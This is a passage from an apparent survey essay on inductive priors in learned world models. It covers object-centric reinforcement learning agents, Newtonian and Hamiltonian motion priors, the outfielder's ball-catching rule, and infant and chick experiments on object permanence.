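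Most of the gain came from the 13 games where the tracker could find every important object. The mean in those games rose from 147.7 to 186.2, or from about 122 to 138 without Krull. In the other 13 games, it rose only from 80.8 to 83.4. One would expect this if the objects were responsible for the improvement.

In Hollow Knight, 100,000 steps amount to about three hours of play. OC-STORM did better overall, most clearly against the Mage Lord:

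| Boss | STORM's win rate | OC-STORM's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mage Lord | 5% | 48% |
| Hornet Protector | 67% | 100% |
| Mantis Lords | 72% | 83% |
| Mawlek | 98% | 98% |
| God Tamer | 70% | 55% |
| Pure Vessel | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from three training runs per boss, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The agent's average score, which depends on the hits it lands, was higher with objects against all six bosses, including the God Tamer.

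In another test, Zhang and colleagues gave the agent only the object vectors and removed objects one at a time. Performance fell most when they removed the object the agent controlled. Without it, the agent can't see the most direct effects of its actions.

The 100,000 steps understate the experience behind OC-STORM, because people chose the objects and the segmentation network had already learned from a large collection of natural images and videos. DIAMOND, a world model that generates detailed pictures, scored highly without built-in objects. It reached a mean of 145.9 on the same Atari games, although it used about 15 times as much computing.

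Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, STICA, learns to find objects at the same time as it learns to act, without object outlines or earlier training. They tested it on eight simulated tasks in which an agent with a first-person view had to reach targets or press buttons among obstacles. STICA's mean score was 12.4, compared with 10.2 for DreamerV3, a leading agent whose world model describes the whole scene with a single state. In a separate task, pushing a particular object to a goal, STICA succeeded 33 per cent of the time and DreamerV3 16 per cent. But DreamerV3 did better on one of the simpler target-reaching tasks, scoring 19.1 to STICA's 13.6.

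Nishimoto and Matsubara then removed parts of STICA to see which ones mattered. An agent with only an object-centric world model did only marginally better than a similar agent without objects. It improved noticeably when the networks that chose its actions and estimated its future reward also worked with separate objects, and again when those networks learned to give more weight to the relevant ones. On these tasks, at least, objects helped the agent more in deciding what to do than in predicting what would happen.

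FIOC-WM provides evidence about the contact assumption. On simulated household tasks for a robot arm, it succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Success fell to 63 per cent when the model had to treat every object as interacting with every other at every step, but only to 77 per cent when each object's constant and changing properties were merged. The largest drop, to 58 per cent, came from removing a two-level controller that first picks an interaction, such as gripping the kettle, and then finds the actions to produce it. This controller relies on information about which objects interact, so the two results support each other.

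### When a better picture does not give a better policy

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) expected that representing a scene as objects would help a simulated robot arm learn to lift a cube. Their model, DLPWM, describes a scene as a set of particles, each with a position, depth, size, transparency and appearance. It reconstructed pictures better than DreamerV3, with an error of 0.038 against 0.050 on a measure of visible difference. Both models had an error of 0.08 when predicting 15 steps ahead. DLPWM also did well on combinations of shape and colour that were absent from its training data.

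However, agents trained with DLPWM earned less reward than those trained with DreamerV3. The DLPWM agents learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but had trouble gripping and lifting it.

To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 moments when the arm touched the cube. The numbers describing the cube's position, size and appearance should have stayed constant until contact, but they began to change up to ten frames earlier, when the arm was close to the cube but not touching it. These errors came just when the agent needed to know exactly where the cube was. Particles also sometimes switched from one object to another.

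The usual tests of prediction can easily miss such an error because they average over the whole picture and many time steps, so a brief shift in the description of one small cube barely changes the score. But the agent uses that description to decide when to close the gripper. Ferraro and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and they have not yet tried their proposed remedy, smoothing each object's description over time. They also ran each experiment only twice.

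Other results show a similar pattern. ObjectZero (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026, *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search*) did better than several other object-centric agents at touching a target with a robot finger and at lifting a block. But it only matched EfficientZeroV2, the agent it was based on, which isn't object-centric. COMET learned faster on average across eight tasks than the agents it was compared with, but it didn't beat them at lifting a block. The network that finds the objects sometimes put the block and the background in the same slot, and no model of the slots' movements can fully make up for that.

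### Swapped identities, liquids and crowds

Slot attention initializes its slots randomly, so the cube may be in slot 2 in one frame and slot 5 in the next. A model that assumes each slot follows one object would treat this as the cube turning into something else. ObjectZero and COMET reduce this problem by starting each frame with the slots from the previous one. STICA lets the order vary and pairs each predicted slot with the most similar slot from the new frame.

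Pairing by similarity can fail when objects look alike. Suppose two identical balls roll towards each other on parallel tracks, starting at positions 0 and 10, and each moves six units between frames, to 6 and 4. The pairing with the least movement matches 0 with 4 and 10 with 6, which swaps the balls and makes each appear to have moved four units instead of six. The agent could avoid this if it knew how fast the balls had been moving and assumed that they would keep going. OC-STORM has a similar difficulty with the Mantis Lords, a group of identical enemies, because its tracker sometimes loses one of them.

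Liquids fit the prior badly in a different way. Water splits when someone pours it from a jug into two glasses, and two puddles merge when they meet, so there is no right number of slots and no answer to which puddle survived. But water still can't occupy the same place as a stone, and it pushes mainly on what it touches. A model could therefore drop cohesion and keep exclusion and contact, for example by treating water as many small particles that follow the same local rules.

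Crowds are difficult because they contain so many people. If a model has ten slots and there are 50 people in view, some slots have to hold several people, who may then walk off in different directions. With 50 slots, the model would consider 2,450 ordered pairs of slots at each step, compared with 90 for ten slots. Assuming that only nearby people affect one another would remove most of these pairs, but many current models start by comparing every slot with every other.

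Walls and empty spaces are also hard to treat as objects. In the Atari game Gopher, the animal moves through tunnels, which are gaps in the ground. In Breakout, the tracker treats the whole brick wall as one object and barely detects the loss of a brick, so including the wall can make the agent play worse. OC-STORM therefore keeps the ordinary picture alongside its objects.

### Do general-purpose encoders make slots unnecessary?

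An encoder is a network that turns an image into features. Large encoders trained on huge collections of images now produce features useful for many tasks, and a world model such as DINO-WM can predict these features directly, without slots.

FIOC-WM's tests included a comparison with DINO-WM on predicting future pictures. On the same kind of error measure as in the cube experiment, the results were close:

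| Simulated environment | DINO-WM, without slots | FIOC-WM, with slots |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm with cubes and switches | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Kitchen | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Household tasks | 0.035 | 0.027 |

Both systems had much lower errors than DreamerV3, which learned its features from scratch. The encoder therefore seems to have contributed more to prediction than the slots did. FIOC-WM succeeded more often than DINO-WM when both learned from recorded data, but it also had the two-level controller, so the slots may not explain the whole difference.

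Dividing the encoder's features into slots generally made the positions and speeds of objects easier to recover from them. It also made colour and shape harder to recover, until the researchers added a separate component for constant properties.

Object-centric models increasingly depend on large pretrained networks. In *Dyn-O*, Wang, Wang and colleagues built slots on the features of a pretrained encoder and tested them on video games with more complicated graphics than the usual coloured shapes. In a game about fish, slots trained without further help often split one fish into several parts, and they scored 0.54 for agreement with the true objects, where 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.80 when the researchers used outlines from a pretrained segmentation network during training and gradually withdrew them. The finished system did not need the outlines, but the segmentation network that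 supplied them had learned to separate objects by training on a very large number of examples, many of which people had labelled or corrected.

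## What does assuming Newtonian motion consist of, and when is it wrong?

An agent can keep track of two identical balls that pass each other by assuming that each one keeps moving as before. This is part of a Newtonian prior, the assumption that objects move roughly as Newton's laws describe.

### The prior as an equation

Let x(t) be an object's position at time step t, Δt the length of a step, F the force on the object and m its mass. The object's latest velocity is (x(t) − x(t−1))/Δt, and the force changes it by (F/m)Δt during the next step. Multiplying the new velocity by Δt and adding the result to the present position gives

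x(t+1) = 2x(t) − x(t−1) + (F/m)Δt²

Suppose an agent sees an object at position 3 and then, one second later, at position 5. If nothing pushes the object, the agent should expect it at 2 × 5 − 3 = 7 after another second. A push with an acceleration of 2 would put it at 9 instead. If the agent then stops pushing, the object keeps moving. It has just moved 4 units, so it should move another 4 and reach 13.

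The equation combines four assumptions. The last two frames are enough to predict the next one, which is a form of temporal locality. An object that nothing pushes keeps its velocity. An action affects an object's position only by changing its velocity. The same law holds everywhere.

To see how much these assumptions help, suppose the dot on the 10×10 wrap-around grid has momentum. The agent must predict the dot's next position from its last two positions and one of four actions, giving 40,000 combinations. An action can change the dot's velocity by up to two squares per step along each axis, so it has 25 possible effects. The bound and accuracy goal are the same as before.

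| What the agent assumes | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| The last two positions and the action determine the next position | 3,684,197 |
| The dot also keeps its velocity, apart from a change that depends on its place and the action | 25,811 |
| Each action also changes the velocity in the same way everywhere | 318 |

Even the first row relies on temporal locality. If the last three positions could matter, the number would be about a hundred times larger.

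### What two frames can and cannot show

A single picture shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how much this matters for world models that learn from pixels. They tried to decode positions and velocities from the models' internal states, and expressed the error as a percentage of the error of a decoder trained on shuffled answers. In a task with a pole hinged to a moving cart, two models that received three frames at a time had velocity errors of 10 to 11 per cent. With one frame, the errors rose to about 130 per cent.

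Two frames are also enough only if the measurements are exact. Suppose each measured position has an independent error of typical size σ. If the agent uses two frames to predict where a freely moving object will be ten steps later, the typical error is about 15σ, but fitting a straight line through ten frames reduces it to about 1.6σ. A longer memory helps with noisy data, provided nothing pushes the object in the meantime.

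### When a key sets the position directly

Many things an agent controls don't have momentum. Suppose pressing a key moves a cursor two squares, from 3 to 5. When the agent releases the key, the cursor stays at 5, but an agent with a Newtonian prior expects it to continue to 7. If the agent tries to brake by pressing the opposite key, the cursor goes back to 3. The dot in the earlier grid examples, which moved one square per action, also had no momentum.

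A slightly more general rule covers both cases:

x(t+1) = x(t) + (1 − c)(x(t) − x(t−1)) + u

Here u is the effect of the action and c is the fraction of its velocity that the object loses at each step. Setting c to 0 gives Newtonian motion without friction, and setting it to 1 gives the cursor's motion. An agent that doesn't fix c in advance has only one more number to learn. Without noise, it could find c by pressing a key once and then waiting. An agent with c fixed at 0 would keep expecting the cursor to glide, however much experience it had.

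### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A designer could leave the prior out if a network learned Newton's laws from being trained to predict. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one would by training a 109-million-parameter transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. Each sequence listed the positions of the planets and their sun at regular intervals, and the network had to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position (R² above 0.9999).

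Such a high score is weaker evidence than it looks, because for Earth's orbit at weekly intervals, the equation without the force, 2x(t) − x(t−1), already gives an R² of about 0.9998. But half of the sequences used six-month intervals, where that equation fails badly, so the network must have learned something about the shape of orbits.

Vafa and his co-authors developed an inductive bias probe to test whether the network had learned mechanics. They retrain the network on many small artificial datasets and examine how it extrapolates from each one, because the way a learner extrapolates from limited data reveals its priors.

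The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions. The network receives only the list of moves. From the left-hand end, "right" and "right, right, left" lead to the same place. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, retrain the network on a few labelled sequences and test it on the rest. If the network relies on the walker's position, it should give those two sequences the same label, however the positions are labelled. The researchers score how consistently the network gives matching answers to sequences that end in the same place, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.48, even though every move it had predicted before retraining was legal. An LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, scored 0.78.

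For the planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 datasets in which the answers were simple functions of this state. After retraining, the network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also retrained the network to output the force on each planet. When they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then retrained it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fit its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none resembled Newton's law. None contained both masses, three left out the distance, and one was the cosine of a cosine of a multiple of one mass. When they gave a model the true state, the same search recovered the correct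 law.

### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and his co-authors had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of initially random numbers, so neighbouring bins started with nothing in common. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these numbers had an R² of only 0.86. Without an accurate map of positions, a network can't work out the distance to the sun, which it needs to calculate the force.

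Liu and his co-authors then tried three assumptions, none of which mentions gravity:

1. **Smoothness.** Nearby positions should have similar representations. Using fewer bins helps, and using the raw coordinates guarantees it. In a simpler test with one coordinate, ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data for an equally good map.
2. **Stability.** With raw coordinates, small errors grew as the network built on its own predictions, until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to cope with an imperfect history. With the right amount of noise, raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every size of training set.
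3. **Temporal locality.** The researchers limited how many past positions the network could see.

The last change determined what the network represented. The researchers looked for quantities they could read out of its internal activity with a linear formula:

| Past positions the network sees | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

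When the network was given two positions, it computed something very close to the force, as Newton would have. Given 100, it appeared to fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

However, the network that saw 100 positions predicted better. Liu and colleagues explain that a fit to a long history is less sensitive to noise, as in the example with ten frames. Temporal locality is therefore a handicap if the only goal is to forecast undisturbed orbits.

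The Newtonian prior's advantage should appear when something disturbs the orbit. After a spacecraft fires its engine, the positions it recorded earlier lie on an ellipse it has left. A network that fits a curve to 100 positions would mostly be using outdated data, while one that works from force needs only two positions from after the burn. An agent that acts is constantly in this situation because each of its pushes starts a new path, so the prior should help most in predicting the effects of new actions.

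Liu and his co-authors suspect that a network that represents force would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this. Their task was also easier than Vafa's, in which the solar systems had different masses. Every planet in Liu's task orbited a fixed sun of the same strength, so its acceleration depended only on its position. And even if researchers can read a quantity out of a network, the network may not use it.

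A training objective can also supply some of the physics. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but also trained the network to output angular momentum, which combines distance and sideways motion and stays constant along an orbit. The network's forecasts improved, although it did not use this extra output to make them.

### Networks that conserve energy

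A stronger prior makes energy part of the network's design. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network that takes an object's position q and momentum p and outputs a single number H, which plays the role of energy. The motion then follows from equations that William Hamilton introduced in the nineteenth century:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

For a weight on a spring, with a mass and stiffness of 1, H is q²/2 + p²/2. The position therefore changes at the rate p and the momentum at the rate −q, which means that the spring pulls harder the further it is stretched. Training adjusts H until these rates match the observed ones. Whatever H the network learns, its value stays constant along the predicted path, because

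dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

This matters for long forecasts. If an ordinary network's predictions lose 0.1 per cent of the energy at each step, 63 per cent is gone after 1,000 steps. Greydanus and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 25 short, noisy recordings of a spring. The two fitted individual steps about equally well, but in longer forecasts the ordinary network's oscillations gradually shrank, although the spring had no friction, while the Hamiltonian network's did not. Another version of the Hamiltonian network, trained on images of a pendulum supplied in pairs to show its velocity, stayed close to the true motion for hundreds of frames.

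*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) found that energy conservation explained little of this success, though it had seemed the obvious reason. Among networks with equally accurate forecasts, the Hamiltonian ones were no better at conserving the true energy. They conserve H, their learned estimate of the energy, which can drift away from the true energy even when its slopes, which determine the motion, are nearly right. Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, meaning it preserves areas in the space of positions and momenta, but training an ordinary network to be symplectic brought no consistent benefit.

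Most of the gain came from the second-order structure of many Hamiltonian networks, in which position changes only through velocity and forces act only on velocity. When Gruver et al. built this structure into an ordinary network, the network had to learn only the acceleration. It performed almost as well as a Hamiltonian network on many systems. The equation at the start of this section has the same structure.

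The Hamiltonian network kept an advantage on chains of pendulums described by their joint angles. Gruver and his co-authors attribute this to the chain's energy having a much simpler formula than its acceleration. The advantage disappeared on pendulums made of springs and described by ordinary coordinates. The general pattern also did not hold on a magnetic pendulum and a rotor, where an ordinary network without any of these assumptions did best.

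Newer results mostly agree. Christou and colleagues gave two models a pair of pendulum images and had each forecast the next 20 seconds. The typical error in the angle was about 50 degrees for the model that predicted image features and 13 degrees for the one that used a learned energy function. With a damped pendulum, the errors were 65 and 3 degrees. But only the energy-based model had also trained on accelerations from the simulator. In a fairer comparison, they trained energy-based and plain second-order models on the same labels, and which did better depended on the system and the measure of error.

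Energy conservation may still matter more for control than for forecasting. Ouyang, Liu and Mallada (2026), in *Symplectic Inductive Bias for Data-Driven Target Reachability in Hamiltonian Systems*, consider an agent that has to steer a system to a target by joining segments of earlier demonstrations. If the agent assumes only that the system's behaviour is smooth, the data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables describing the system. But a system that conserves energy tends to return close to earlier states, so the agent gets repeated chances to join a segment it knows. Under the paper's conditions, the amount of data needed depends on the system's geometry and how it recurs, instead of on the number of variables.

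### Friction and collisions

Greydanus and his co-authors also tried their network on measurements from a real pendulum, which slowly lost energy to friction. The network predicted a pendulum that kept nearly all of its energy. They acknowledge that this is a fundamental limitation and that friction needs a separate model. *Discovering Phase Space Structure in Learned Hamiltonian Systems* (2025) describes a later design that includes one, the *port-Hamiltonian* network, which separates the motion that conserves energy from losses and outside forces. Gruver and colleagues found that a plain second-order network modeled drag nearly as well as a more elaborate design of this sort and used far fewer parameters.

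A wrong assumption about friction causes only a small error at first, but the error grows as an agent predicts further ahead. Suppose a ball is at 5, has just moved 2 units and loses a tenth of its velocity at each step. An agent that ignores friction predicts that the ball will be at 7 after one step, when it will really be at 6.8. For ten steps ahead, the agent predicts 25, but the ball will have reached only about 16.7, and it will never pass 23. An agent that checks the ball's position at every step may hardly notice the error, but it will make an agent miss when planning a long shot at billiards.

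Collisions cause larger errors. Suppose a ball moves from 3 to 5 and then hits a wall at 6, which sends it back at the same speed. The agent expects it at 7, but it is at 5 again. After seeing the ball at 5 twice in a row, the agent concludes that it has stopped and predicts 5 again, but the ball is back at 3. One bounce therefore spoils two predictions, the first because the agent doesn't anticipate the bounce and the second because the frames on either side of it give a false velocity.

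Newton's laws still hold during the bounce, but the force rises from zero to a very large value over a tiny distance. Such jumps are hard for neural networks to learn because the networks tend to represent smooth functions. Hamiltonian networks did worse than ordinary ones on every simulated walking or hopping robot that Gruver and his co-authors tried, and the plain second-order network did best. These robots have motors and repeatedly strike the ground, so they neither conserve energy nor move smoothly.

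One remedy is to predict where the jumps will occur, using the object prior. *RiCo* (2026) breaks each collision into a few local contacts between nearby surfaces, then computes their combined effect on each object. *A Smooth Analytical Formulation of Collision Detection and Rigid Body Dynamics* (2025) replaces the jump with a steep but smooth force. Another option is to switch between several simple rules of motion, as the game-playing agent AXIOM does. Piles of objects remain difficult. *RigidFormer* (2026), which predicts the motion of rigid objects and keeps their shapes exactly constant, has the most trouble when many objects stay in contact.

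These networks are also of limited help with unfamiliar objects. According to *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), energy-based networks and their extensions generally fit one system at a time. A network that has learned the energy function of one pendulum has to learn a new function for a spring.

### Does catching a ball require any of this?

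An agent may be able to deal with moving objects without predicting their paths. The usual example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a long, high hit. The fielder could watch the ball and run so that its image keeps rising at a steady rate.

*Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* gives the exact rule. Let h be the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If h rises at a constant rate, the ball will reach the fielder. If the rise speeds up, the ball will fly over their head, and if it slows down, the ball will land in front of them.

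| Where the fielder stands | h after 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 metres away (too close) | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| 80 metres away | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90 metres away (too far) | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed, its distance or the strength of gravity. Fink, Foo and Warren tested this rule against two other theories, including one that fielders use an internal model of physics to calculate where the ball will land. Their results favoured the rule, and Warren said this went against popular theories that people carry a model of physical laws in their heads (Brown University, 2010).

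Simulated agents can also succeed with a poor model of motion. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a world model and a policy together, scored highly on tasks such as swinging up a pole even when its model's predictions from pixels became inaccurate within a few steps. Its scores on the pendulum and cart tasks fell sharply when they removed the parts trained on reward and made the agent plan with the model alone, because those parts had been making up for the model's errors.

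The fielder's rule does, however, rely on the acceleration due to gravity, g, and the ball's horizontal speed, v, being constant. If a ball will land at the fielder's position after T seconds, its height at time t is (g/2)·t·(T − t) and its distance from the fielder is v(T − t). Dividing height by distance gives h = gt/(2v), which rises steadily only because g and v are constant. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high hits whose spin makes them loop or turn sharply near the top. It suggests that even professional players may find these hard to catch because the method they learned on ordinary balls becomes unreliable.

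Newer evidence suggests that people do use an expectation about gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, point out that under normal gravity the image rule and a model that predicts the landing point lead to almost the same running path, so the earlier experiment could not have distinguished them. The researchers therefore had people chase balls in virtual reality and made gravity 10 per cent stronger or weaker on some trials. A person who expects normal gravity will overestimate how long a ball stays up when gravity is stronger, so they should run differently. The 11 participants whose data were analysed did so, and the image rule predicted a different pattern of paths even after the researchers gave it extra adjustable parameters.

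These people relied only partly on their expectation of normal gravity. Their paths were best explained by a weight of 19 per cent on normal gravity and 81 per cent on the gravity they were seeing. When the ball disappeared shortly before landing and they had to judge when it would arrive, the weight on normal gravity was closer to 50 per cent. A prior should count for more when there is less to see, as it did here. But the study was small, and the participants never caught the ball because it always vanished.

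Prediction also helps with problems the rule leaves unsolved. Russo, Maselli and colleagues (2025), in *Gravity Prior and Temporal Horizon Shape Interceptive Behavior under Active Inference*, note that a catcher has to overcome delays in the nervous system. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres during a delay of a fifth of a second. A catcher using the rule compensates by constantly correcting, which works only while the ball stays in view and there is time to adjust. A fielder also can't use the rule to tell at the outset whether a ball is within reach. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that people did not base this judgement on the rule.

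An agent that only has to catch balls can therefore manage with the rule, but one that must also throw them, bounce them off walls or choose which to chase needs to know how its actions affect a ball's motion. The theorem by Richens et al. implies this for agents with a wide enough range of goals.

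## Do animals and people begin with these assumptions?

The people who chased balls in virtual reality relied partly on an expectation of normal gravity. They may have been born with it or learned it from years of watching things fall. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether the assumption that objects persist is inborn or learned.

### Two views of where the knowledge starts

Elizabeth Spelke, a psychologist at Harvard, is the best-known defender of the view that some of these assumptions are inborn. According to Spelke (1994), young infants infer the hidden motions of objects from the principles of cohesion, contact and continuity. The first two were introduced with the object prior, and continuity means that objects travel along connected and unobstructed paths. In *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023), Spelke argues for six early systems of "core knowledge", each of which works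 automatically and unconsciously in its own domain. In her view, children add to the core principles as they grow but do not replace them.

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that infants build the idea of a lasting object through their own actions. He noticed that before about nine months, infants do not search for a toy they have just watched someone cover with a cloth, although they can lift a cloth and grasp a toy. He concluded that for a young infant, an object stops existing when it goes out of sight.

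*Acting Up* (Pezzulo, Vosgerau and colleagues, 2016) defends a modern view related to Piaget's, drawing on O'Regan and Noë. On this view, a child acts, notices regularities in what follows, and so masters one sensorimotor contingency after another. Pezzulo and colleagues don't claim that infants start with nothing, and they report that most action-based theories allow for inherited biases but not for whole inherited cognitive processes. For example, newborns follow a triangle of three dark blobs for longer if two of the blobs are at the top, as in a face. Monkeys easily learn to fear snakes from a video of a frightened monkey, but hardly ever learn to fear a flower when it replaces the snake in the same video.

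Both sides therefore accept that infants have priors, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies they must. They disagree about whether these priors are about objects or only make some things easier to notice and learn.

### A screen that passes through a box

To pass Piaget's test, an infant has to pull away a cloth to grasp the object under it, and young infants are generally bad at such sequences of actions. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) introduced a test in which infants only had to look. It was an early use of the violation-of-expectation method, which compares how long infants look at possible and impossible events.

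Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the experiment with 24 infants aged about four and a half months. Each infant first watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, usually until they looked for only half as long as at first. For half of the infants, a box then stood behind the screen. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped at 112 degrees, where it would have touched the box. In the impossible event, the screen kept going until it lay flat, while an experimenter secretly lowered the box out of the way. The screen then swung back to reveal the box, undamaged. The other infants saw the same two screen movements without a box.

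Baillargeon also tested 40 infants between three and a half and four months old. As a whole, this group showed no reliable preference. She then separated the infants who had quickly lost interest in the swinging screen from those who had taken longer:

| Infants | Seconds spent looking at the full swing | Seconds spent looking at the short swing |
|---|---|---|
| 4½ months, box behind the screen | 29.2 | 17.7 |
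| 4½ months, no box | 15.1 | 16.2 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, lost interest quickly | 23.8 | 14.7 |
| 3½ to 4 months, box, lost interest slowly | 23.5 | 27.7 |

Researchers who divide a group after seeing the results can easily find chance patterns. But Baillargeon found the same split when she repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and a Mr. Potato Head in place of the box.

Even younger infants seem to expect solid things to block one another. Perez and Feigenson (2022) describe a 1992 experiment by Spelke and others in which a ball rolled behind a screen towards a wall. Infants of two and a half months looked longer when the screen lifted to show the ball on the far side of the wall.

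None of this shows that the expectation is inborn, because an infant who is awake for eight hours a day has had about 600 hours of visual experience by two and a half months. Baillargeon left the question open. She suggested that infants might be born with a learning mechanism that needs only a few observations, such as that their own hands sometimes hide objects and are sometimes hidden by them.

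### Surprise or novelty?

A weakness of the rotating-screen test is that infants might look longer at the impossible event because the screen's swing is familiar. In that event, the screen makes the same full swing they have been watching, while in the possible event it makes a new, shorter one. Infants often prefer to keep looking at something until they have taken it in, and only later prefer something new.

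Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, turned this into a model that they could test:

looking time = L ± CS ± CB ± P

L is the infant's general level of looking. CS is added if the screen's swing differs from the one the infant got used to, and subtracted if it is the same. CB works the same way for the presence of the box, and P is added for impossible events and subtracted for possible ones. A negative CS means the infant prefers the familiar swing.

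They got three groups of infants, 36 in all, used to different events, then showed every infant the same four test events. A model with only the novelty terms fitted the looking times well, and adding P barely improved the fit. The 12 infants who went through Baillargeon's original sequence looked at the possible event for an average of 18.7 seconds and the impossible one for 13.9, but this difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, with 52 infants, those who had seen the first event three times were more likely to prefer the familiar swing than those who had seen it seven times.

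Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, reply that the results from infants who saw no box rule out this explanation. With P set to zero in the model, infants who see a box should look at the full swing for L − CS + CB seconds and at the short swing for L + CS + CB, a difference of −2CS. Without a box, the times become L − CS − CB and L + CS − CB, and the difference is again −2CS. The preference should therefore be the same in both groups, but Baillargeon's infants looked 11.5 seconds longer at the full swing with a box and 1.1 seconds less without one. A preference for the familiar should also have been strongest in infants who were slow to lose interest, but those infants showed no reliable preference.

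Other experiments avoid the problem by skipping the first phase. Infants of four and a half months saw only the test events. They looked longer when a hand let go of a box in mid-air and the box stayed there than when the hand let go of it on a platform. The difference disappeared when the hand kept hold of the box.

In another experiment, a tall toy rabbit passed behind a screen with a high window but did not appear in the window. Infants of five and a half months looked longer at this than at a short rabbit doing the same. But if they had first seen two tall rabbits standing on either side of the screen, they looked equally long at both events. Margoni and colleagues think the infants inferred that one rabbit stopped before the window and another came out at the far end. Novelty alone does not easily explain why this hint made a difference.

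Bogartz and his co-authors failed to repeat the original result, and that failure is harder to dismiss. Margoni and colleagues warn that more than two different test events can confuse infants, and the infants in Bogartz's study saw four. This may explain the failure, but one of these three reviewers invented the test, and a group of 12 infants is too small to settle the matter.

Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months. Within each study, they measured a surprise effect and a novelty effect. The surprise effect was how much longer infants looked at the first unexpected event than at the first expected one. The novelty effect was how much longer they looked at the first expected event, which was visually new, than at the last repetition before it. The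 surprise effect averaged 2.1 seconds (0.29 standard deviations) and the novelty effect 1.7 seconds (0.24 standard deviations).

The novelty effect was larger in studies that let infants grow bored first, which made no difference to the surprise effect. The surprise effect was smaller in older infants, while the novelty effect did not vary with age. This is good evidence that infants respond to something besides visual novelty, because if surprise were only a response to visual change, the same conditions should strengthen or weaken both effects. But many of the studies were about people's goals instead of objects, and one of two tests for publication bias suggested that some weak or negative results were missing. The average surprise effect is also small, so a single experiment with a couple of dozen infants can easily miss it or exaggerate it.

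Other measures of surprise give mixed results. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, secretly swapped one object for another in front of six-month-olds. The infants' looking time rose as much as it did for an ordinary new object, but they looked towards other people more after the swap.

Pupils also widen with surprise. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports this widening only in the older group. Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, found no clear widening in 21 infants aged 9 to 10 months, in tests that included cohesion and solidity. These results weaken the case that infants have the same expectations at three months, though the absence of one sign of surprise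 doesn't prove that the infants expected nothing.

Replications across many laboratories could settle more. One of them, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025), did not find the preference for helpful characters that earlier infant studies had reported. Another, *ManyBabies 5*, is designed to test when infants switch from preferring familiar things to preferring new ones. No project on this scale seems to have repeated the experiments on hidden objects.

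### Chicks raised in virtual worlds

Researchers can raise chicks, unlike human infants, in a world where nothing ever goes out of sight. Chicks walk soon after hatching and try to stay near the first object they see. For *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), Wood, Ullman and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and put each in a chamber that displayed a virtual room. For four days, each chick saw one object moving around the room, which contained nothing the object could pass behind.

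In the tests, two screens rose from the floor and the object moved behind one of them for two minutes. All eight chicks spent more of the first minute near that screen than near the other. In a harder version, one screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back with the object hidden behind it. Seven of the eight chicks followed the correct screen. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so each bird's results are reliable even though there were few birds.

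Wood and colleagues then raised eight more chicks with an object that repeatedly moved behind one of two screens. For four of the chicks, it always came out from behind the same screen, while for the other four it came out from behind the opposite screen, as if it had teleported. The two rules are equally predictable, so a learner without any prior about objects should pick up either one. The chicks saw thousands of examples, yet when the object stayed hidden, all eight spent more time at the screen where it had disappeared.

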